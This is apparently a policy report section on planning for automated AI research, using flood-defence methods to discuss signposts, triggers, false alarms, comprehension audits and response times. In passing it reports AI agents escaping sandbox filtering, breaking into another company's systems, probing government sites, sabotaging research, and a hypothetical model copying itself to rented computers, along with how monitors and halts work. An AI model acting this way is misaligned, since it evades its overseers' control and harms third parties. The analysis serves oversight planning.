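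Some early choices are hard to reverse whatever the plan allows. Pumps on the IJsselmeer would remove one kind of water storage. An AI company that publishes a model can't recall every copy, and a government that allows thousands of unmonitored data centres may later find them too costly to convert. A planner who values flexibility might therefore firmly restrict a few irreversible steps from the start. Companies would see this as a loss of flexibility, since preserving a future government's choices partly means limiting theirs today.

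Rules that keep changing have drawbacks. Companies may delay investments until after the next review, or spend money on lobbying that they could have spent on safety. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener in treating regulation as a technology that reduces some risks and creates others. It still favours adaptive rules, with periodic reviews and checks on how earlier ones have worked. Learning from experience is a poor way to manage extreme risks, because the first such event could leave no chance to correct the rules. For these risks, the paper recommends that regulators first specify the extreme outcome and then use scenarios to plan for it before it appears.

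Periodic reviews and preset triggers create different kinds of uncertainty for companies. After a review, officials can change almost anything. With a preset trigger, a company knows what the new rule will be but not when the change will come. The owner of a wall on the Thames, for example, knows how high the wall must be, though the deadline may move. Governments could give AI companies similar certainty by publishing the requirements for each level of capability in advance.

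That certainty disappears if officials can rewrite the requirements whenever they like. But they need some way to correct mistakes, because the first version of any rule for automated research will probably contain several. One compromise is to let officials bring deadlines forward quickly when evidence changes, but require a slower public process to change the requirements. The Environment Agency's first full update moved a deadline by 15 years without changing the required height of the walls.

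## Choosing signposts and setting triggers

An adaptive plan fails if nobody notices in time that conditions have changed. Planners therefore choose quantities to watch, called signposts, and set a trigger for each, the value at which a prepared response begins. Unlike sea level, automated AI research has no agreed measure.

### What makes a good signpost

The Netherlands has a national programme to protect the country from floods and drought. Ten experts, known as its Signal Group, watch for developments that should change the plan. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, give the tests that the group's signposts should pass:

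- People can measure it.
- It moves early enough for planners to prepare and carry out the response.
- It is reliable, with few false alarms and few missed ones.
- It convinces the people who have to act.
- It fits the way their institutions make decisions.

The people affected should also see the choice of signposts as fair.

Planners work backwards to find out how early a signpost must give a clear signal. They estimate when the current policy will stop meeting its goals, then subtract the time the next action needs. If a dike will be too low in 2060 and a higher one takes 15 years to plan and build, they must decide by 2045. Even an accurate signpost is useless for that decision if its signal isn't clear until 2050.

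Signposts close to the cause of a change usually move first. Sea level rises before flood damage does, and fewer other things affect it. Flood damage is more convincing to a minister because the plan should prevent it, but it also grows when people build more houses on low ground. The Dutch programme monitors both kinds of signpost and looks for earlier versions of the same signal. For example, alarms for closing the storm barriers are more frequent than closures, so a trend in the alarms should show up sooner.

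The events that planners most want to detect are often too rare to measure well. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, show this with floods in Niamey, the capital of Niger. They imagine that planners in 1985 agreed to raise the city's levees if the risk of flooding rose above once in 25 years. One signpost, the largest flow in the past 25 years, is close to what the planners care about, but a single unusual year can change it. Another is the average of each year's highest flow over 15 years, which is steadier but barely responds if only the extremes get worse.

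In the real records up to 2013, the average started to rise in 1997, while the 25-year maximum stayed below its trigger until 2010. Raso and colleagues call the average an early warning and the maximum a confirmation. But neither gave clear grounds for higher levees until 2012, 15 years after the average started to rise.

They also say the set of signposts should cover every uncertainty that could make the plan fail and be as small as possible. Rainfall and land use both affect floods, but if planners would respond to either by raising the levee, they only need to watch the river. Likewise, a government whose only response is to limit AI research may not need to know whether better ideas or better code sped that research up. Extra signposts can even do harm if they depend on one another, because planners may mistake their agreement for confirmation. For example, three figures that all come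 from one company's ratings of its own model are closer to one signpost than to three.

### Candidates for automated AI research

Toner and colleagues arrange the work of AI research as a ladder, with the tasks that seem hardest to automate at the top.

| Rung | Typical work | Benchmarks as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and leadership | Setting a direction, choosing priorities | None known |
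| Ideas | Proposing experiments, drawing lessons from them | None known |
| Experiments | Carrying them out, gathering data, analysing results | A few |
| Engineering | Writing and debugging code, running computer clusters, designing chips | Several |

AI can't fully automate research until it can do the work on the top two rungs. Evidence about those rungs may therefore appear only shortly before full automation, leaving governments little time to prepare. Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. This is sensible, but a ladder with four rungs provides only three intervals, and the last ends when AI reaches the top rung, which is too late to start preparing.

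*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some track how much of the research AI does, some track how fast AI is improving, and others concern the oversight gap, which is the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The next table assesses nine of the metrics. Most of the weaknesses it lists come from the paper, but some of the ways to game a metric do not.

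| Signpost | Leads or lags | Main weakness | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research benchmarks | Leads | The tasks are tidier than real research, and models soon reach the top score | Train on the test questions, or publish only the good results |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | May lead, since permission comes before use | Written rules can differ from practice | Keep strict rules and grant routine exceptions |
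| Staff surveys on productivity | Lags | People misjudge how much AI helps them | Answer in the company's interest |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result | Lags | AI may not have caused the improvement | Leave out the best internal methods |
| Time researchers spend directing and checking AI | Lags | Software can't record thinking done away from the screen | Relabel activities |
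| Share of computing power that AI uses for internal work | Lags | Demand from customers also affects it | Relabel research as customer service |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Lags | It also rises when chips get more expensive | Move costs between accounts |
| Number of human researchers | Lags, perhaps badly | Companies may keep hiring until just before full automation | Use contractors |
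| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research | Lags | Nobody can count the attempts they miss | Define an attempt narrowly |

Most of these metrics measure automation that has already happened. Benchmark scores change earlier, because AI has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. But no one can tell from a high score how close full automation is. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

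A small change in a metric can also mean a large change in research speed. Under Amdahl's law, going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the limit on research speed tenfold, though the metric rises only nine points. A trigger based on the automated share should therefore be set well below the top of the scale, because each point near the top raises the limit the most.

Companies' incentives may change once a metric becomes a trigger. They now have some reason to exaggerate how much they have automated, because automation impresses investors. If a high reading could bring limits on their research, they would have a reason to understate it. Reported automation could then level off just after the rule takes effect, and officials might conclude that the danger had passed. Figures that also appear in a company's accounts or electricity bills are harder to misreport than survey answers. Outside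 organizations could collect some of the other figures, as they already do with many benchmarks.

### The latest readings

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development Claude was leading. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a person, and Epoch AI tracks general capability across many tests.

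| Signpost | Latest reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | 26 percent in August 2026 | Under 1 percent in February |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 46 percent in October 2026 | 23 percent in March |
| METR's task length | Doubling about every seven months, on data from January 2026 | About every four months since 2024, according to some analysts |
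| Epoch AI's capability trend | No recent speed-up as of August 2026 | Anthropic's own tests show a faster trend since its Mythos models |

The first two rows show rapid change inside the companies, but each figure is an average over very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can supervise and approve Claude's work, as Anthropic's definition of leading a task requires, without understanding it.

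METR's measure is the signpost that researchers cite most often, but it may stop giving reliable readings well before AI can automate most AI research. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, notes that it is hard to assemble test tasks that take people several days. Toner and colleagues think AI will probably have to handle tasks that take people months before it can automate most AI research.

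Sources disagree on the last row. Fist and colleagues report both Anthropic's faster trend and Epoch AI's finding of no speed-up, and conclude that there is little evidence yet on whether partial automation is accelerating AI in general. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, is more definite. He says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI increasingly helps to build AI, and that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen at Anthropic and across the industry.

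Both measures could be accurate. The share of research that Claude leads is close to the cause of any acceleration, like sea level, while Epoch AI's index is close to the effect, like flood damage. The first would rise sharply with little change in the second early in an intelligence explosion, but also if some other part of research, such as access to chips, had become the bottleneck.

There is now some evidence from the third rung of the ladder as well. Fist and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic's models had to propose and test their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent in five to seven days, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. This was only one project, and its result was easy to score, but a planner tracking how quickly AI moves up the ladder should record it.

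### Why the second doubling may be too late

Even with a perfect measure of software efficiency, a government could not infer the returns to software research (r) from how long the first doubling takes. In the invented growth example, the first doubling after full automation takes six months whether r is 2, 1 or 0.5. Watching that doubling more closely would hardly help. After three months, software would be 1.37 times better with r at 2, 1.41 times with r at 1, and 1.5 times with r at 0.5. The explosive case, with r at 2, is the slowest of the three at that stage, by a margin far too small for any existing measure to detect.

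The timing of the second doubling distinguishes the three futures. It comes shortly after month 10 in the explosion, at month 12 in the steady future and at month 18 in the fizzle. If the response takes six months, a government that starts when it sees the second doubling in the explosion will have its limits in force at about month 16. By then, software will have passed 16 times its original efficiency.

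| When the six-month response starts | Software when it takes effect, r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first doubling | 5.8 times better | 4 times better | 3 times better |
| At the second doubling | 23 times better | 8 times better | 5 times better |

Starting at the first doubling avoids most of this growth, but the government then limits research in all three futures, because it can't yet tell them apart. Real officials would have a harder time than this imaginary government, because they might disagree about whether the second doubling had happened. Published estimates of past efficiency gains differ that widely.

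A late response can make an adaptive plan worse than having no plan. The earlier table of invented losses favoured a plan to prepare now and slow down on a trigger, but its figures were based on the response arriving in time. Suppose it arrives late. The loss in the fizzle stays at 10, because the trigger never goes off. In the steady future it rises from 15 to 30, because people bear the losses from a slowdown that comes too late to do much good. In the explosion it rises from 45 to 85, almost as much as if the government had done nothing.

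| Policy | Loss in the fizzle | Loss in the steady future | Loss in the explosion | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| Slow now | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Trigger plan with a late response | 10 | 30 | 85 | 45 |

Minimax regret now selects slowing down immediately. The trigger plan's maximum regret was 10 when the response came in time, and it is now 45.

The late plan does even worse on expected loss. If p is again the chance of an explosion and the other two futures split the rest equally, the late plan's expected loss is 20 + 65p, compared with 10 + 80p for proceeding and 35 + 5p for slowing now. The late plan never has the lowest expected loss, because it beats slowing now only if p is below 25 percent and beats proceeding only if p is above 67 percent.

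| Chance of an explosion | Proceed | Slow now | Late trigger plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0 | 35.5 | 26.5 |
| 40% | 42.0 | 37.0 | 46.0 |
| 70% | 66.0 | 38.5 | 65.5 |

If the chance of an intelligence explosion is between 25 and 67 percent, the late plan is the worst of the three. When the plan worked, a sceptic who put the chance at 10 percent and a worried colleague who put it at 70 percent could both support it. Now the sceptic wants to proceed and the colleague wants to slow down, so they are arguing about the odds again.

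The same calculations show how late the plan's response can be before the plan stops being worth choosing. If the other losses stay as they are in the late version, the plan is still the best choice for some values of p, the chance of an explosion, as long as its loss in an explosion is below 70. With a loss of 60, for example, it is best when p is between 25 and 43 percent. A government that can't respond fast enough to keep the loss below such a limit should stop describing the plan as a compromise and choose between the other two options.

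### False alarms

A more sensitive trigger reduces the risk of responding late but causes more false alarms. Suppose officials take a reading every quarter for two years, and each reading has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the eight readings is 57 percent (1 − 0.9⁸).

Officials could require two alarms in a row. This cuts the chance of a false alarm over the two years to about 6 percent, but it delays the response by three months. In the invented explosion, waiting three months after the second doubling means the limits take effect at month 19, when software is about 270 times better. The equation is close to breaking down by then, so the exact figure means little, but the harm from the delay clearly outweighs the benefit of fewer false alarms.

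Another option is to watch two signposts and act only when both give an alarm. If each has a 10 percent false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the chance of a joint false alarm over eight quarterly readings is about 8 percent, with no extra delay. But this rule misses more explosions. If each signpost detects an explosion 80 percent of the time, both detect it in the same quarter only 64 percent of the time. Acting when either one gives an alarm catches more explosions but raises the chance of a false alarm over two years to 81 percent. These figures depend on independence, which two metrics from the same company are unlikely to have.

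An alarm with known error rates can still bring people closer to agreement. Suppose it sounds 80 percent of the time when an explosion is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. After one alarm, the sceptic who started at 10 percent should put the chance of an explosion at 47 percent, and the worried colleague should move from 70 to 95 percent. Both estimates are now above the one-in-three level at which slowing now beats proceeding in the invented table, so the two agree on slowing even though they still disagree about the odds.

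This works only if they accept the error rates before they see the reading. Toner and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate can explain away evidence after it arrives. If officials remember only that an alarm went off at some point in the past two years, that should hardly change anyone's mind, because at least one alarm in two years is more likely than not even when nothing is wrong.

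Matching the response to the strength of the signal is probably the best way to reduce the harm from false alarms. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish weak signals, which justify studies and preparation, from strong ones, which justify changing the plan. When the Dutch Signal Group warned that sea-level rise might accelerate, the programme ordered more research and kept its building schedule.

A government could do the same in the growth example. It would start preparing its six-month response at the first doubling, and finish only if the second doubling came within five months. In the explosion, the second doubling comes in time and the limits take effect at month 12, when software is about six times better instead of 23. In the other two futures, the government cancels the limits after five months of preparation. Such a false alarm would waste some officials' time but wouldn't slow research,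 so it would be much easier to justify to the public than an unnecessary slowdown.

### The companies' own thresholds

Some AI companies have already set triggers for automated research in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to precautions for dangerous models. Chan and colleagues describe three of them as they stood in March 2026.

| Company | Threshold | What someone has to measure |
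|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year | The speed of AI progress |
| OpenAI (its "High" level) | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The productivity of its researchers |
| Google DeepMind | A model could significantly accelerate AI development | What a model could do |

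Anthropic's threshold is the closest to what people fear, because a company can't cross it unless progress has sped up. A company could cross OpenAI's threshold while a shortage of chips kept overall progress at its old pace. But Anthropic's threshold is also likely to be the last of the three to give a signal, because automation has to come first and its effect on a year's progress takes a year to observe.

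The growth example shows how much this could matter. If the normal pace is one doubling every six months, two years' normal progress is four doublings. In the explosion, the current pace reaches twice the normal rate at about month 12, but progress measured over the previous 12 months doesn't reach four doublings until between months 16 and 17, when software is already 26 times better. A company could avoid the delay by estimating the current pace from shorter periods, but those estimates would be noisier and produce more false alarms.

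Google DeepMind's threshold could be reached first, because it concerns what a model could do, even if nobody has used it for research yet. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the threshold also leaves the most to judgement, since two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a 30 percent speed-up is significant.

A trigger can be vague and early if responding to a false alarm would do little harm. When a model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold, the recommended response is strong security against theft of the model, which is worth having even if research never accelerates sharply. A trigger for slowing research would need a firmer definition, because a mistake would do far more harm.

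Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a trigger for its newer automation metrics, meaning a level at which it would limit anything. The share of research led by Claude therefore fails one of Haasnoot and colleagues' tests, because it isn't connected to any decision. Anthropic could change this by announcing, for example, that outside auditors will get more access if Claude leads half of its research. Even an arbitrary number would let people see that the trigger was getting close and argue about it beforehand.

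### Researchers' doubts about red lines

A red line is a trigger with a drastic response, such as a government order to stop. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere about red lines (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

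Their main doubt was about definitions. A forecasting researcher argued that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less closely it tracks the risk of an intelligence explosion. "No AI may improve itself without human control" describes the danger well, but nobody can test for it. Officials could instead test whether a model scores 90 percent on a coding benchmark, but a harmless model might reach that score and a dangerous one might not. Raso and colleagues found much the same trade-off between relevance and observability in their work on flooding at Niamey.

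Others worried that officials might draw a line too early, which could block useful work, or too late for it to help. One company researcher thought AI might reach any threshold set in the near term without much happening, which would make the threshold look "pretty silly" afterwards. Another called checking compliance "a nightmare".

Events since the interviews support part of this criticism. When Field and colleagues asked interviewees which milestones would change their minds, they suggested success in mathematics competitions and AI systems that could train a new model on their own. AI has since matched the best human competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Field describes software that repeatedly changes code, trains a model and checks the result. Neither development settled the argument about recursive self-improvement. If governments had made either one a red line,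 they would have had to halt research or admit that crossing the line did not justify a halt.

However, the interviewees gave their examples in answer to a question about evidence, and nobody had designed them as triggers. Red lines designed for that purpose might work better. One former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That trustworthiness matters when rivals don't trust one another's judgement, because two governments may prefer a crude rule that both can check to a sensible one that depends on somebody's opinion.

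Five of the sceptics clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. These reports would give officials better signposts, but not triggers for action. Outsiders may need them because companies may keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected this, and only four expected companies to release such models to the public. If companies do keep them internal, a government that tests only public models would be watching old ones, and its signposts would fall further behind as research sped up.

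The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews are better evidence of which objections exist than of how many researchers hold them.

### Testing whether people still understand the research

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger that doesn't require defining a dangerous level of AI. In a comprehension audit, independent experts pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, much as in an oral examination for a doctorate. The researchers have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, and they can't use AI to produce their answers. At least one person must understand each important part. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in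 the field knows.

If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, up to suspending a whole department's right to release anything. People get little notice of the meeting so that they can't learn the answers in advance. A failure should not affect anyone's career.

One reason to think such failures are possible is a statement by Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. Bodkin and colleagues quote this statement and also present broader evidence from the code of 224 organizations that develop AI in public. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their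 earlier level on changes with visible AI use, and to 46 percent on other changes.

People still formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without visible AI use, so they seem to be approving code they examine less closely. Fewer comments could also mean the code has improved or automated tools now catch the simple mistakes. Public projects may also differ from secret ones. The figures are a good reason to run audits, but we can't tell from them what the audits would find.

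The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of its projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Auditors can find failures with fewer audits by choosing projects with warning signs, such as large changes that nobody commented on.

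False alarms are a problem here too. If auditors wrongly fail 5 percent of teams that understand their work, the chance of at least one wrongful failure in 17 audits of such teams is 58 percent. The proposal limits the damage because a single failure pauses only the releases that depend on that piece of work, and the team can appeal. A government that uses audits to trigger a slowdown of a whole company should base the decision on the share of audits failed rather than on a single failure.

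This trigger is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on r. Someone who expects a fizzle may still want engineers to understand the products they release. If an explosion began, AI would produce research faster than people could follow it, so failures should rise and reveal the explosion without anyone having to measure the speed of progress. The limit would also loosen automatically if better tools helped people keep up.

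But a model could be unsafe even if its team could explain every part of it, for example because it was about to give one company enormous power. Each team might also understand its own project while nobody understood how quickly the projects were advancing AI together. Audits therefore cover the goal of keeping human oversight better than the other goals in a government's frame, and the government would also need signposts for speed and for the gap between internal and public models.

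Comprehension audits would also be expensive to run well. The auditors need months of access to a company's code and plans, and few independent organizations have people with the necessary expertise. If the company pays the auditors or can end their access, they have a reason to be lenient. Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which the company agrees to review and respond to any problems but does not commit to stopping its research.

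## Making sure the response happens in time

A trigger helps only if people respond to it in time. Someone has to notice that events have crossed it, tell the people in charge and get them to act. Until 2026, planners could only guess how long this would take for AI. That year's emergencies provided some real timings, although most came from accidents rather than a speed-up in AI research.

### Where the time goes

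Response time has five parts:

- Detect: somebody, or a monitoring system, notices the change.
- Report: the news reaches the people who can respond.
- Decide: they agree on what it means and what to do.
- Act: they give an order that others have to follow.
- Take effect: the thing they wanted to stop actually stops.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was working on a search task in which it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours.

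Detecting and reporting therefore took less than 20 minutes, while deciding and acting took more than two hours. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set staff a deadline for the most serious alerts. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If the September alert fell under that rule, the run should have ended in under an hour.

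According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has since built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system operates on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. If the control system fails, the models also stop.

The 35 seconds cover only the last two parts of the chain. If staff still took two hours to decide, an agent could stay online almost as long as before. It probably matters more that software now stops the work automatically and calls the security team when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to decide. This is sensible when a false alarm wastes only some training time, but few people would want software to halt a whole industry in the same way.

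### Getting the news outside the company

A government can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about. Several US states now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI has adopted its own deadlines for telling the public.

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
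| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| OpenAI's voluntary public disclosures | 6 business days for clear cases, 12 after a minor investigation, longer for complex ones |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the main New York and California deadlines, and CPO Magazine gives the one for Illinois. OpenAI announced its deadlines on September 16 and disclosed six earlier incidents. The oldest dated from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), so the public heard about it about 11 months after it happened.

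These deadlines apply to incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A company whose AI starts doing half of its research hasn't had an incident, so it could reach the most important trigger for recursive self-improvement without having to report anything within 72 hours. California comes closest to covering this case. It requires large developers to give the state a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months.

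The next table uses invented figures to show what a government might gain by speeding up each part of a response. It assumes a trigger based on quarterly readings, so the average wait for the next reading is about 45 days.

| Part | Days now | Improvement | Days afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 45 | Monthly readings | 15 |
| Report | 15 | A 72-hour deadline | 3 |
| Decide | 30 | None | 30 |
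| Act | 60 | A law passed in advance | 5 |
| Take effect | 30 | None | 30 |
| Total | 180 | | 83 |

The reporting deadline saves 12 days and the law saves 55. Other figures could change the order, but the calculation is worth doing before anyone puts political effort into the part that is easiest to legislate. Once the government has made all three improvements, deciding on a response and waiting for it to take effect account for 60 of the remaining 83 days, and these stages depend most on whether people want to respond.

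### What people had planned and what they improvised

| Response in 2026 | Planned or improvised |
|---|---|
| June: the US government restricts access to two Anthropic models | Improvised, using an existing legal power |
| June: the government asks OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | Improvised |
| July: OpenAI halts risky research work after its models break into another company's systems | Improvised |
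| August: OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and holds back its largest run | Partly planned |
| September: OpenAI stops the run that got online | Planned, but apparently slower than its own rule |
| September: OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Improvised, with stated conditions for ending it |
| November: OpenAI describes its 35-second halt | Planned |

The Anthropic order was the fastest government response. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined security concerns (Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, 2026). Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 three days earlier. The company withdrew both models and restored them on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*,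 2026).

Officials could move that quickly because export controls already gave them the legal power to act, although Congress had not designed that power for this purpose. As Goldstein describes it, the order concerned who could use the models, not whether Anthropic could use them to build better ones. A government that wanted to slow automated research would need a different order, and might lack the legal power to issue it.

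Two weeks later, the administration relied on a request to OpenAI. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. A request is quick because it needs no legal authority, but a company can refuse it.

OpenAI's August pause followed two events. In July, models in a cybersecurity test escaped their restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had defined that level in advance as a trigger for safeguards during development. But the company chose the length and scope of the pause as it went along, and admitted that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

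Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the upgrades OpenAI made that summer proved insufficient. The September pause ran until October 1. 日本時事新聞 dates its start to September 20, the day of the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision on about September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. If Condon's date is right, OpenAI took hours to stop one run but about five days to decide to stop the others.

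### Why people may not respond

A company that slows down bears the expense and delay alone. OpenAI says its August measures brought "great cost and delays", and it estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as what it monitors. While OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

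Governments face the same problem. Condon reports that in September, Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Isaak Mengesha writes in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* that companies have a reason to keep their triggers vague, because a precise commitment limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors.

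OpenAI has paused twice without waiting for anyone else, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. But both pauses lasted only weeks, followed embarrassing publicity, and dealt with security flaws that engineers knew how to look for. A company that paused because its research was going too fast would have no flaw to fix, so it would be harder to decide when to end the pause. That may be why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement would be difficult.

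### The threshold experiments

Climate researchers have studied the same problem in experiments with real money. In a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, students played in groups of six and started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever money they had left. Otherwise, they faced a known chance of losing it all. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

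| Chance of losing the rest | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | None |

Each member's fair contribution was €20. When the risk of losing the remaining money was 90 percent, members of a group that cooperated each kept €20, while members of a group that gave nothing could expect to keep €4 each. Half of the groups still failed narrowly.

These students knew exactly how much they needed. In later experiments, published in 2012 and 2014, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg made the threshold uncertain. Cooperation collapsed when players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere in a wide range, but groups often still avoided the loss when the range was narrow. Mengesha cites the 2014 experiment as showing that doubt about either the location or the consequences of a threshold makes cooperation collapse. The 2012 results support that only for the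 location, because doubt about the size of the loss made little difference.

An invented example shows why the location matters. Ten companies must together put enough computing power into safety to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 80. Each unit of computing power costs 1. Nine have contributed 135 units in total, and the tenth is deciding whether to add 15.

| What the companies know about the threshold | Chance of disaster without the 15 units | With them | Expected saving for the tenth company |
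|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 150 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| It is between 140 and 160 | 100% | 50% | 40 |
| It is between 100 and 200 | 65% | 50% | 12 |

In the first two cases, paying 15 is worthwhile. In the last, the company would pay 15 to save itself 12, so it keeps its money, even though its contribution would save the ten companies 120 between them. The other companies can make the same calculation.

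Recursive self-improvement resembles the last case, because nobody knows how much automation is too much. Unlike the students, companies can negotiate for months, and governments can punish companies that don't contribute. The experiments are therefore a warning about what happens without such arrangements, but they aren't a forecast of how AI companies will behave.

### A registry of response plans

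Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans for these crises, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be dated and follow a standard format so that the authority could compare them and look for gaps.

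Suppose a model copies itself to rented computers. The AI company plans to ask the cloud provider to shut those computers down, but the provider plans to wait for a court order, and no government agency plans to seek one. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they leave the model running. The registry would reveal this gap before the crisis.

The most obvious objection is that a company can file an impressive plan that it has no intention of following. Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger came. This would work only if the bond were large enough. If a month of continued research were worth $500 million to a company, a $50 million bond would hardly affect its decision. New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for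 a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

Secrecy is another difficulty, because attackers or competitors could learn from a detailed plan where a company is weak. The scenarios could be public while only the authority and the organizations involved saw the responses. That would protect secrets, but outsiders could no longer check whether the authority was doing its job. Outside checks matter because of a third objection, that the process could be captured. Companies might persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios, and officials might add scenarios that enlarged their own powers. Mengesha relies on rotating membership and regular reviews to limit both.

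Mengesha accepts that no registry can guarantee compliance, but argues that starting with an imperfect one now would be better than waiting for a perfect one. It would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. That is a good case for a pilot. But the registry mainly reduces uncertainty about what others will do, and in the example of the ten companies, the last one already knew what the others had contributed. It held back because it didn't know where the threshold was. Filing plans would not remove that uncertainty, so the bonds and rewards are essential to the proposal.

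### Company promises and agreements between states

The registry lies between two other kinds of commitment.

| Commitment | Who can change it | How others check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's safety policy | The company | Mostly from what the company publishes | The company judges itself |
| A registered response plan | The filer, but openly and with a possible penalty | The authority reviews plans and runs exercises | A plan may exist only on paper |
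| An agreement between states | The states together, unless one leaves | Inspection and monitoring | Much of the technology does not exist yet |

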